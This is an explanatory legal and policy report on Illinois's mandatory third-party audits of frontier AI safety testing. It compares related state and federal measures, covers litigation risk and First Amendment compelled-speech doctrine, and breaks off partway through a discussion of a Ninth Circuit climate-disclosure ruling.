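# Mandatory Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Safety Testing: Whether the Laws Can Last

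## What a mandatory safety audit is and how such a law can fail

A mandatory safety audit is an outside examination that an AI company must by law pay for. An independent body checks, usually once a year, whether the company tests and controls its most capable models as the law and the company's own published rules require. Publicly traded companies have long had to pay for similar audits of their finances, but the requirement is new for AI safety. Illinois was the first US state to require these audits, under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The requirement takes effect in January 2028.

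The audit duty falls only on large frontier developers. A frontier developer is a company that trains an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), that probably means a handful of firms today. The most likely candidates are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit, the five developers that a group of nonprofits sued in November 2026 in the hope of freezing advanced AI development (Atkins, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*, 2026).

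### What developers test and who checks it

Suppose one of these companies announces that its new model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon. This risk is central to the law, since the definition of catastrophic risk in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* begins with expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

A developer can base such an announcement on several kinds of test. Its staff can ask the model graded questions about virology. They can hire biologists to try to get dangerous instructions out of the model despite its refusals, which is known as red-teaming. They can also run an uplift trial, in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for weapons work, some with the model and some with ordinary internet search, and compare how far each group gets. The developer then checks the results against a threshold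 in its frontier AI framework, its published document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A model that crosses the threshold is supposed to get stronger safeguards or stay unreleased. The public sees a summary of the results, often in a "system card" that the company issues with the model.

A reader of that summary cannot tell whether the novices worked with an earlier version of the model, or whether the biologists had only two days. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds outside the laboratory, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. The paper argues that self-assessment is weak because a developer's own staff cannot foresee every danger and are prone to groupthink, and because the company that judges whether a model is too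 risky to release is also racing to release it.

More disclosure would not solve this problem, because details of how a model fails a biological test are useful to the people the test is meant to guard against. Developers already withhold some of those details for that reason. The proposal is therefore to have someone independent examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues have an interest in the matter, since several of the co-authors work at organizations that test or certify AI systems. But they do have some evidence that outsiders can find safety problems. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. This is weaker evidence about auditors whom a reluctant company must hire, because developers had invited the institutes.

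California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks, but the law firm Akerman notes that neither state has a clear way to verify that developers follow them. Illinois added the audit to fill that gap. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that the process works in practice.

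### An audit and the checks it resembles

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. The auditor therefore needs a claim or a standard to audit against. An evaluation needs neither, because it is a test that measures what a model can do or how it behaves.

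To test the biological claim, an evaluator runs the novice trial and reports how many more steps the novices completed with the model's help. A compliance auditor works mostly with the company and may never type a question into the model. He reads in the framework that the developer promised to run a novice trial before every major release, then asks for the protocol, the date, the model version, the raw results and the record of the meeting that approved the release. From these he decides whether the developer kept its promise.

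A developer can thus pass a compliance audit with a model that does help novices, if its framework promised only a weak test and the company ran it. It can also fail with a harmless model because it skipped a test it had promised. The Illinois audit is a compliance audit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the requirement relatively modest for that reason, and gives an example of a commitment that no auditor could meaningfully check: "we may also solicit external expert input". A company could comply with that wording without ever consulting an outside expert.

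Brundage and colleagues propose a more ambitious exercise under the same name. Their auditor would also verify the safety claim itself, with deep access to unpublished material, and would rate how far readers can trust the conclusion on a scale of AI Assurance Levels. Much of the disagreement over whether audits are worth having arises because some people mean the first exercise and others mean the second.

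Three other arrangements are easy to confuse with an audit. In a government inspection, public officials use legal powers to demand records or enter premises, and the company faces penalties if it refuses. An inspector who doubted the biological claim could order the company to hand over the trial data and could have the state's scientists repeat the work. In Illinois, a private auditor examines the company instead, and the state receives a redacted report.

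In certification, a certifier compares a product with a fixed technical standard and passes or fails it, and the law or the market may require a pass before anyone can sell the product. To certify the biological claim, someone would first have to settle which tasks the novices attempt, how many novices take part, and how much improvement is too much. Experts have not agreed on such benchmarks. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that a representative of TechNet, a technology trade group, raised a version of this problem in committee, objecting that private actors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection would nearly defeat the case for a certification scheme. It has less force against a compliance audit because the developer's own framework supplies most of the standard, though an auditor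 must still judge whether a company has "substantially" complied.

A voluntary outside review can use the same tests as a legally required audit, but the developer has more control over it. The developer chooses the reviewer, negotiates a private contract, and has a large say over when the review happens, what it covers and what anyone publishes. An institute might get the model for two weeks before launch, find that it gives novices some help, and see one reassuring sentence from its findings in the system card. The company can also decide not to invite the institute back. A statutory audit removes that choice and the option of keeping the whole report private.

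### How an audit law fails

A law of this kind is durable if it can avoid three failures. A court could strike it down, a legislature could repeal it or federal law could preempt it, or it could stay in force and change nothing. Other regulations have failed in each of these ways.

A Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to keep records of their guests and show them to any police officer on demand, and it made refusal a crime. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held the inspection rule unconstitutional because it gave hotel operators no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. The Court left cities free to require the records and to inspect them under a procedure with that safeguard. A legislature can easily include such a safeguard when it drafts an inspection law, but a court can strike down the inspection rule if it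 is missing.

Colorado's legislature replaced the state's AI Act before any court had ruled on it. The state adopted the act in 2024 to curb discrimination by automated systems that help decide on matters such as jobs and loans. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the US Justice Department both sued. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which is built around notices to the public. The privacy group EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described the original rules as already repealed, even while federal officials were still attacking them. The sequence shows that a law can lose its substance without any judge finding fault with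 it, though it does not prove that the lawsuits caused the rewrite.

Congress could also end the Illinois audit duty through preemption, without any action by Illinois, because under the Constitution a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, explicitly addresses third-party auditing. Keith (2026) noted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law as of December 2, 2026.

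The closest precedent for a law that stays in force without effect is itself an audit law, New York City's Local Law 144. It forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers for their 2024 study, *Null Compliance*, and found audit reports from 18. Nobody could say how many of the others broke the law, because it lets each employer decide whether its software counts as a covered tool. An outsider cannot tell an employer that ignores the law from one that has concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not apply.

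Guarding against one of the three failures can make another more likely. A legislature worried that courts will strike down the law can let developers redact more, narrow what the auditor may examine, or let the company set the standard. Each of these concessions leaves fewer grounds for a legal challenge, but also limits what the auditor can find.

### How a challenge to the law would run

To challenge a law in federal court, a company needs standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant's enforcement of the law causes and that a court order would remedy. The company does not have to break the law first. If it faces a credible threat of enforcement, it can bring a pre-enforcement challenge, a suit to block a law before the state has penalized anyone under it. A developer that sues over an audit due in 2028 must still persuade the judge that the dispute is already real, for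 instance because it has to spend money on preparation now.

A company challenging the law in federal court would seek an order against the official who enforces it, because states are generally immune from private suits there. In Illinois that official is the attorney general, who has exclusive authority to bring civil actions under the Act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A trade association can also sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them could have sued alone. This may matter because Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and would be awkward plaintiffs, while the trade groups NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it and have challenged state technology laws in court before.

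The federal government can also sue, and it can name the state itself as the defendant. The Justice Department set up an AI task force in January 2026 and has since folded it into a broader one, whose tasks include coordinating the department's own civil suits in the field, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The department can also back a private plaintiff, as it did in xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. In August 2026 a federal judge was weighing an injunction in that case (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). Nobody appears to have sued over the Illinois Act.

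A preliminary injunction is a court order that bars enforcement of the law while the case is pending. Because a case can take years, this order often matters more than the final judgment. The judge considers whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, how that harm compares with the harm to the other side, and where the public interest lies. The irreparable harm requirement helps explain why companies like to argue from free speech. Courts treat even a short loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable, but they generally don't treat the cost of hiring an auditor that way, although some make an exception where a state's immunity means that the company could never recover the money. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), such an order generally protects only the parties to the case. That limit would do little to preserve Illinois's audit requirement,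 because it applies to so few companies that a single association with the right members could win an order covering most of them.

A company can challenge an audit law on its face or as applied. A facial challenge asks the court to hold a provision invalid in general, for example on the ground that no state may ever force a developer to hire a safety auditor. An as-applied challenge asks only that the state not enforce the provision against this company in these circumstances. A developer might bring one to avoid publishing a passage of an audit report about how its model answered questions on a particular pathogen. Facial challenges are hard to win, though the hotel owners in Los Angeles won theirs. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent two cases about social media laws back to the lower courts because nobody had worked through the full range of situations to which each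 law applied. As-applied challenges usually have to wait for facts, and there will be no Illinois audits before 2028.

If a court strikes down one clause of a law, it must decide whether the rest stays in force, a question known as severability. The engrossed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the one that left the state Senate, says the Act's provisions are severable. A judge who objected only to the audit clause would normally remove it and keep the requirements to publish frameworks and report incidents. That would leave Illinois with something close to California's law.

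Where a suit is heard depends on which state's law it challenges. A suit against the Illinois attorney general would ordinarily start in a federal trial court in Illinois, where that official works, even if the developer has its headquarters in San Francisco. The appeal would go to the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, in Chicago. Appeals over California's statute would go to the Ninth Circuit, and those over New York's to the Second. Each of these courts follows its own precedents and the Supreme Court's, but is not bound by the other circuits. A developer suing Illinois could cite a Ninth Circuit ruling that California may not compel developers to publish their frameworks, but the Seventh Circuit could reject that argument. If it did, the conflict between the circuits would give the Supreme Court a reason to take the case.

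## What the statutes and bills require

Any court that hears a challenge will start from the words of the audit clause. In Illinois, that clause is in section 10(d) of SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no amendment after the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5, so the engrossed version should match what Governor Pritzker signed. The House vote was 110 to 0.

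### The audit clause in Illinois

The clause requires a large frontier developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The audit covers only section 10 of the Act. Under that section the developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework and publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report critical safety incidents and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor has no direct duty to check whether a developer concealed an incident from the state. The auditor might still find one, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the audit must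 check whether the developer followed it.

The framework covers only catastrophic risk, which under the Illinois Act means the risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count toward the $1 billion. The Act caps the penalty for a developer's first violation at $1 million.

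Law firms have summarized the Act's starting dates differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the disclosure statement that developers file with the state and the whistleblower rules as the duties that begin in 2027, while Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes most of the Act as effective then. The Act's text supports Wilson Sonsini's description. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and only the framework and audit requirements start later, on January 1, 2028. Incident reports, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements therefore all start in 2027. During that year, a large developer must summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework, even though Illinois does not yet require it to have one. This should matter little in practice, since California already requires large developers to publish a framework.

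The Act requires a developer to hire an auditor each year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. It does not specify the period an audit must cover or when the auditor must finish, so a developer that hired its auditor in the autumn of 2028 could properly publish its first report in 2029.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that had brought in safety researchers for earlier work could qualify, as could a small testing laboratory that knew how to conduct an audit. The developer chooses the auditor, and no state official has to approve the choice. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest".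 Owning shares in the developer would plainly disqualify an auditor, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract would.

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, forbid notes and copies, and impose a duty of confidentiality. "Materials" clearly covers test protocols and raw results but not interviews with safety researchers, and a developer could argue that it doesn't cover the model itself. An auditor who wanted to repeat a test might therefore have to rely on the developer's goodwill.

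The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to a written body of rules. The General Assembly did not assign anyone to write such rules for frontier AI, so for now auditors have to adapt existing rules from other fields.

The auditor must report whether the developer "has substantially complied" with section 10, describe and explain any material deviation, and recommend improvements. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a novice trial before every release, but skips one trial in a year with six releases. If the skipped trial was for a minor update, an auditor could reasonably find substantial compliance and either mention the lapse or leave it out. If it was for the company's most capable model, he should report a material deviation even though the developer ran the other five trials. The Act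 defines neither "substantially" nor "material", so two competent auditors could disagree about cases in between.

Besides this finding, the report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has put senior people in charge and given them real authority. It must also list the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe the auditor's methods and the nature of the information reviewed, and be signed by the lead auditor. The description of methods may be the most useful part for outsiders, because it should show whether the auditor read only documents or also examined the raw test results. A clean finding deserves more trust if the auditor examined those results.

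Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe and justify each removal as far as those concerns allow. It may not remove material because it is embarrassing, or because it is confidential business information that falls short of a trade secret, though it may restrict the auditor's note-taking to protect such information.

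No one in the state government is assigned to check the redactions. The two offices can request access to the report, but the Act gives them only the version "with redactions". Another provision exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public records requests, so officials are evidently allowed to have one, but no clause entitles them to demand it. The attorney general might obtain the full text in a lawsuit. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed and for five years afterward.

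The developer pays the auditor directly and also pays its share of the state's cost of administering the Act. A developer that skips the audit, publishes a false statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is little for companies of this size. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and private citizens cannot sue under the Act. After a hearing, the emergency management agency can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a developer that fails to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it.

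An unfavorable audit report has no automatic consequence. But failing to follow the framework is a violation, so a report that records a deviation gives the attorney general a reason to investigate, unless that passage is redacted. The Act contains no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report.

### What the other states require

California and New York impose most of the same duties as Illinois but do not require an audit. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the three laws very similar in scope and substance apart from this requirement, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes their definitions and enforcement as nearly identical. An earlier version of New York's bill contained an audit clause, but the final law does not. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish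 its framework and comply with it.

| Measure | Status | Who has to act | What it requires on audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Large frontier developers | Hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Enacted | Large frontier developers | No audit; publish and follow a framework |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted | Large frontier developers | No audit; duties much like California's |
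| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | A state agency, and auditors that seek designation as IVOs | Agency sets the criteria for IVOs by January 1, 2028; no developer has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | AI auditors | Register with the state from January 1, 2029; no developer has to hire one |
| Virginia SB 384 | Enacted 2026 | A legislative commission | Study whether to create a framework for IVOs |
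| FRONTIER Act, section 4 (H.R. 9925) | Pending in the US House | Large frontier developers, as the bill defines them | Annual compliance audit from one year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5 (H.R. 9925) | Pending in the US House | Very large frontier developers | Ongoing assessment by a federally licensed IVO |

California's two newer laws are less demanding than they sound. They establish a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI models, as CIO Dive reported, but the framework's rules apply to auditors. The final text of the first law, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require a company "to engage an IVO [independent verification organization] or to undergo a covered AI audit" in order to develop or operate AI in the state. The Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedures for suspending one by January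 1, 2028. It must first consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Once designated, an IVO must report every year on its methods, its funding and any changes in how it manages conflicts of interest.

A developer has little reason to pay for such a review unless a customer or insurer asks for one or another state's law requires it. If someone sues the developer over harm its model caused, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case but does not decide it. The legislature had considered a stronger incentive. An early version of the bill, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models. A court would then have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and an injured person would have had to prove otherwise.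 Later versions would have created a state AI safety commission, and one of them, according to a California State Assembly analysis, covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits of legal compliance. The legislature removed all of this before the governor signed the bill.

AB 1405 is stricter, but it regulates the auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state will open a registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date no unregistered person may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit. A registered auditor may not take on a client in which it has an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It must also give the client a report with a signed statement that the auditor followed the law. The state can investigate misconduct, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney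 general. Accountants are partly exempt because a state board already supervises them. An earlier version barred auditors from accepting a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law forbids this only while the auditor is taking part in the audit.

This law could affect the Illinois audits. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that checks whether a San Francisco developer followed its framework might therefore be conducting a covered audit, even if only Illinois required the audit, because California law also requires the developer to follow the framework. The firm would then have to register in California from 2029. Registration would subject it to a form of discipline that the Illinois Act lacks, though only from a year after the Illinois audit duty begins.

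As introduced, Virginia's SB 384 would have let private bodies apply to the Virginia Information Technologies Agency for a license to act as IVOs, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026). A substitute proposed by the Senate's finance committee, in the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), replaced the license with a study and became law. The statute directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to examine whether a framework for IVOs is feasible, and it requires nothing of developers or auditors. The study includes existing standards for reducing risk, how well the effectiveness of risk-reduction measures can be assessed, what other states do, and the cost to Virginia. The report is due November 1, 2026, according to BillTrack50.

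### The FRONTIER Act

The most demanding text is a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte. The lower of its two tiers of duty would require an annual compliance audit, in wording that closely follows the Illinois clause, including the finding on whether the developer "has substantially complied". This tier would apply to developers that over the preceding 36 months had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Like the Illinois text, the bill calls the developers it covers "large frontier developers", but the term covers a slightly different group. For example, a heavily funded start-up with $100 million in revenue could fall under the federal duty but not the Illinois one.

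The federal audit would be stronger in three respects. The auditor could demand "timely access" to personnel and systems as well as materials, which would settle the doubt about interviews and live models. A developer that redacted its published report would have to send the full version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for the frameworks and review them at least once a year. The audit would be narrower in one respect, since it would cover only compliance with the framework, while an Illinois auditor must also check the transparency reports and the other duties in section 10.

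The upper tier would apply to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would also have to retain a licensed IVO, which would judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough. To get a license, an IVO would have to show its independence from the AI industry and submit its benchmarks and methods to the Under Secretary for approval. It would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to answer any recommendations in writing. The IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the answer was adequate.

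If officials thought a developer had redacted too much of an IVO's report, they could ask the Under Secretary to read the original and decide. The bill would also protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits if a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe, unless an injured person could prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection might persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it would also remove one reason for them to be careful. The duty to retain an IVO would begin only a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with the capacity for the work, so an administration that disliked the scheme could delay it by granting licenses slowly.

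Under the Illinois Act, the state agency must designate a federal law that requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the Act's and meets its other conditions. A developer may then comply with the Illinois Act by following the federal rules. The FRONTIER Act would probably make this provision useless, because its section 9 targets state laws such as SB 315, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

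### A weak framework, perfectly followed

These laws and bills contain three ways to organize an examination. In Illinois, the developer hires the auditor and the state has no say in the choice. Under the upper tier of the FRONTIER Act, the developer also hires the auditor, but must choose from bodies the government has licensed. Under the third, the state would examine the developer with its own staff. The federal bill contains a limited version of this approach, but none of these measures creates a permanent corps of examiners.

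Suppose a developer commits in its framework to one two-day red-teaming session before each release. Under the framework, a model is too dangerous only if it writes a complete, correct recipe for a biological weapon in a single answer. The developer holds every session, records the results and never sees such a recipe. Biologists object that a novice would gather the help in pieces over many conversations, and that two days is too short to test whether a novice could do this.

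An Illinois auditor would have to report that this developer substantially complied. Section 10 requires a developer to describe how it defines its danger thresholds, but it sets no minimum for them. The auditor's recommendations are supposed to concern "policies and processes for ensuring compliance", and this developer already complies fully. The Act would let him criticize the threshold in his assessment of internal controls, but would not require it, and the developer could choose another auditor the next year. The attorney general could not penalize the developer for making weak promises. He might have a case if the developer had told the public that its testing rules out dangerous help to novices, since the Act prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

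The audit would still confirm to readers that the developer held its sessions, and critics could then concentrate on the threshold. If the developer had recently lowered that threshold, it would have had to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The Act is also easier to defend in court because neither Illinois nor the auditor claims to decide how safe a model must be. But it gives a company a reason to promise little, since an auditor can catch it breaking any specific promise.

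A licensed IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have to address the threshold directly, because its job is to judge whether the framework is adequate. It could report that the threshold misses the main danger and recommend longer trials with novices. The risk of losing its license would counteract some of the pressure to please a client. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

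However, the bill's criterion is hard to apply. It defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO would have to compare a small chance of an epidemic with the expected value of, say, faster drug research and cheaper software. A developer with a popular model could argue that even a poor biological safeguard passes this test. If the IVO disagreed and the developer refused to change its framework, the bill would impose no direct penalty for the refusal, though it does penalize a late or dishonest answer. Such a penalty would have to come from the Under Secretary's regulations, which must address when corrective action is mandatory.

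The result would be different for a smaller developer or in California. A company below the "very large" tier would face only the federal compliance audit, and its framework would pass if it met the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. In California, the developer could voluntarily hire an IVO, receive the same criticism and do nothing about it. SB 813 would not require it to publish the findings.

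A state examiner with his own laboratory could test the model without relying on the framework. If he ran a two-week trial and found that novices got substantial help, the developer could not rebut his finding by showing that it had faithfully run its two-day sessions. He would still need a legal standard that let him act on the finding. Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Before making a final finding, the Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment, but only if the department had already published relevant methods. The Secretary could issue a provisional order for 45 days on a preliminary determination, and the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

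This power is meant for emergencies, and a weak framework is not usually an emergency. An official who found that the model gave novices modest but real help would struggle to call the danger imminent, and the developer could go on using its framework. To order a better framework, the official would need a rule stating how much help is too much. Neither Illinois nor Congress has written that rule, and the bill would leave it to the Under Secretary and the IVOs.

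## Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. A state that orders a developer to publish something about itself is regulating the developer's speech. A developer seeking a preliminary injunction against an audit law would probably begin with a compelled speech claim.

Much of what Illinois requires is business conduct rather than speech, such as hiring an auditor, giving the auditor files and paying the fee, and the First Amendment barely limits such requirements. Its protection of speech applies when the developer must post the redacted report and a summary on its website, and when it must state its own view of how dangerous its models are. A court could therefore block the publication requirement and leave the audit requirement in force.

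### The three tests

A judge in a compelled speech case first decides how strictly to examine the law, and that choice often settles the outcome. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards.

Courts apply strict scrutiny by default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which roughly means that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest. States rarely pass this test, which also applies to laws that single out speech by its topic. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit applied it to block California from enforcing a law that protects workers who skip their employer's meetings on politics or religion.

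Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection. The usual test comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about New York's ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities. The law must directly advance a substantial state interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The Supreme Court later relaxed the last requirement to a reasonable fit between the law and its purpose. Lawyers call this test intermediate scrutiny, and a state with good evidence can pass it.

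The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose that possibility. Under this test, a state may compel a purely factual and uncontroversial disclosure if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive once a court decides that *Zauderer* applies.

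If a state orders a developer to publish the dates on which it tested a model for biological weapons risk, a court would probably choose one of the two easier tests, because the dates are facts about a product. If the state orders the developer to say whether the model's benefits to humanity justify the danger, strict scrutiny is likely, because the answer is an opinion on a disputed public question. Most real disclosure duties fall between these examples, and judges disagree about how to classify them. Some treat speech as commercial only if it comes close to proposing a sale, while others include any facts that buyers or investors would use. Judges also disagree about how broadly *Zauderer* applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have applied it to warnings about cigarettes, sugar and cell phone radiation, but that a minority of judges would limit it to correcting deceptive advertising.

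### The argument against the audit duty

A developer would argue that the Act compels it to speak, that the required speech is either not commercial or too controversial for *Zauderer* to apply, and that Illinois demands more speech than public safety requires. The developer could still win if a court rejected the second argument, because a commercial disclosure requirement can fail *Central Hudson* if it demands too much speech.

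Illinois could hardly deny that an order to post a report on a company's website compels speech. A state has a stronger defense when the report goes only to officials. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected an investment manager's claim that filing its holdings confidentially with the Securities and Exchange Commission was compelled speech. The court reasoned that the manager's only audience was the regulator.

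The Ninth Circuit was less accommodating in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), which concerned a California law requiring online businesses to write reports on the risks their services pose to children and how they would reduce those risks. The reports were confidential, but the court saw no reason why that would exempt the requirement from the First Amendment. It applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement because, as Sokhansanj and Arnold recount, businesses had to "opine on" the risk that children would see harmful content. In March 2026, the same court threw out most of a later injunction against the rest of the law because NetChoice was unlikely to prove the law invalid on its face, according to Reuters (2026).

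The argument that a disclosure is too controversial rests on *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. A second notice, for unlicensed centers, merely said that they were unlicensed. It failed even the *Zauderer* test because California had shown only a hypothetical need for it and the required format was burdensome.

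The Ninth Circuit extended this reasoning to corporate reports in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required social media companies to report how they moderated content in categories the state chose, including hate speech and misinformation. The court held that these reports were not commercial speech and that the law probably failed strict scrutiny. But it suggested that a state could require a company to disclose its terms of service and existing moderation policies.

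Illinois would reply that an audit of safety testing has little in common with abortion or hate speech, because the auditor reports whether a company did what it said it would do with a product it sells. In *NIFLA*, the Court allowed for such laws when it said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a local rule requiring cell phone shops to warn customers about radiation. People disagreed about the danger, but the court reasoned that the warning did not make the shops take sides in a heated political controversy.

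This reply works for the record of what the developer did, but it is weaker for statements about how dangerous a model is. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that courts have also struck down mandatory cancer warnings about acrylamide (a chemical in fried and baked food) and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about whether an AI model could help cause a catastrophe.

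To argue that Illinois demands too much, a developer would again cite *NIFLA*, where the Court said California could have told women about its services itself. The developer would say Illinois could likewise read the audit reports and issue its own statement. The state would answer that publication lets customers, insurers and outside scientists judge the work for themselves, that the developer may redact secrets, and that the duty applies to only a handful of very large companies.

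Neither Illinois nor anyone else can yet show that published audits make frontier models safer, because no developer has had to undergo one. A developer might add that the catastrophe itself is hypothetical, which is a serious objection after *NIFLA*, where the Court faulted California for offering only a hypothetical justification for a disclosure requirement. Illinois would do better to argue that the Act addresses an existing problem, which is that companies make safety claims outsiders cannot check. That argument might be enough under intermediate scrutiny but probably not under strict scrutiny.

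### The ruling on California's climate laws

The most useful recent precedent is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on November 9, 2026, in which the Ninth Circuit considered two California climate disclosure laws. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes them as the first of their kind in any state. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report publicly on the financial risks they face from climate change. Business groups asked for a preliminary injunction against both laws and won about half of what they wanted.

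The Ninth Circuit let California collect figures on a company's own emissions (Scope 1) and on those from the energy it buys (Scope 2). According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority held that these figures are commercial speech because they are facts about the company's own operations that matter to investors, and compared them to "product warnings in capital markets". The court applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether *Zauderer* would have allowed an easier test. It credited California's studies showing that this kind of mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

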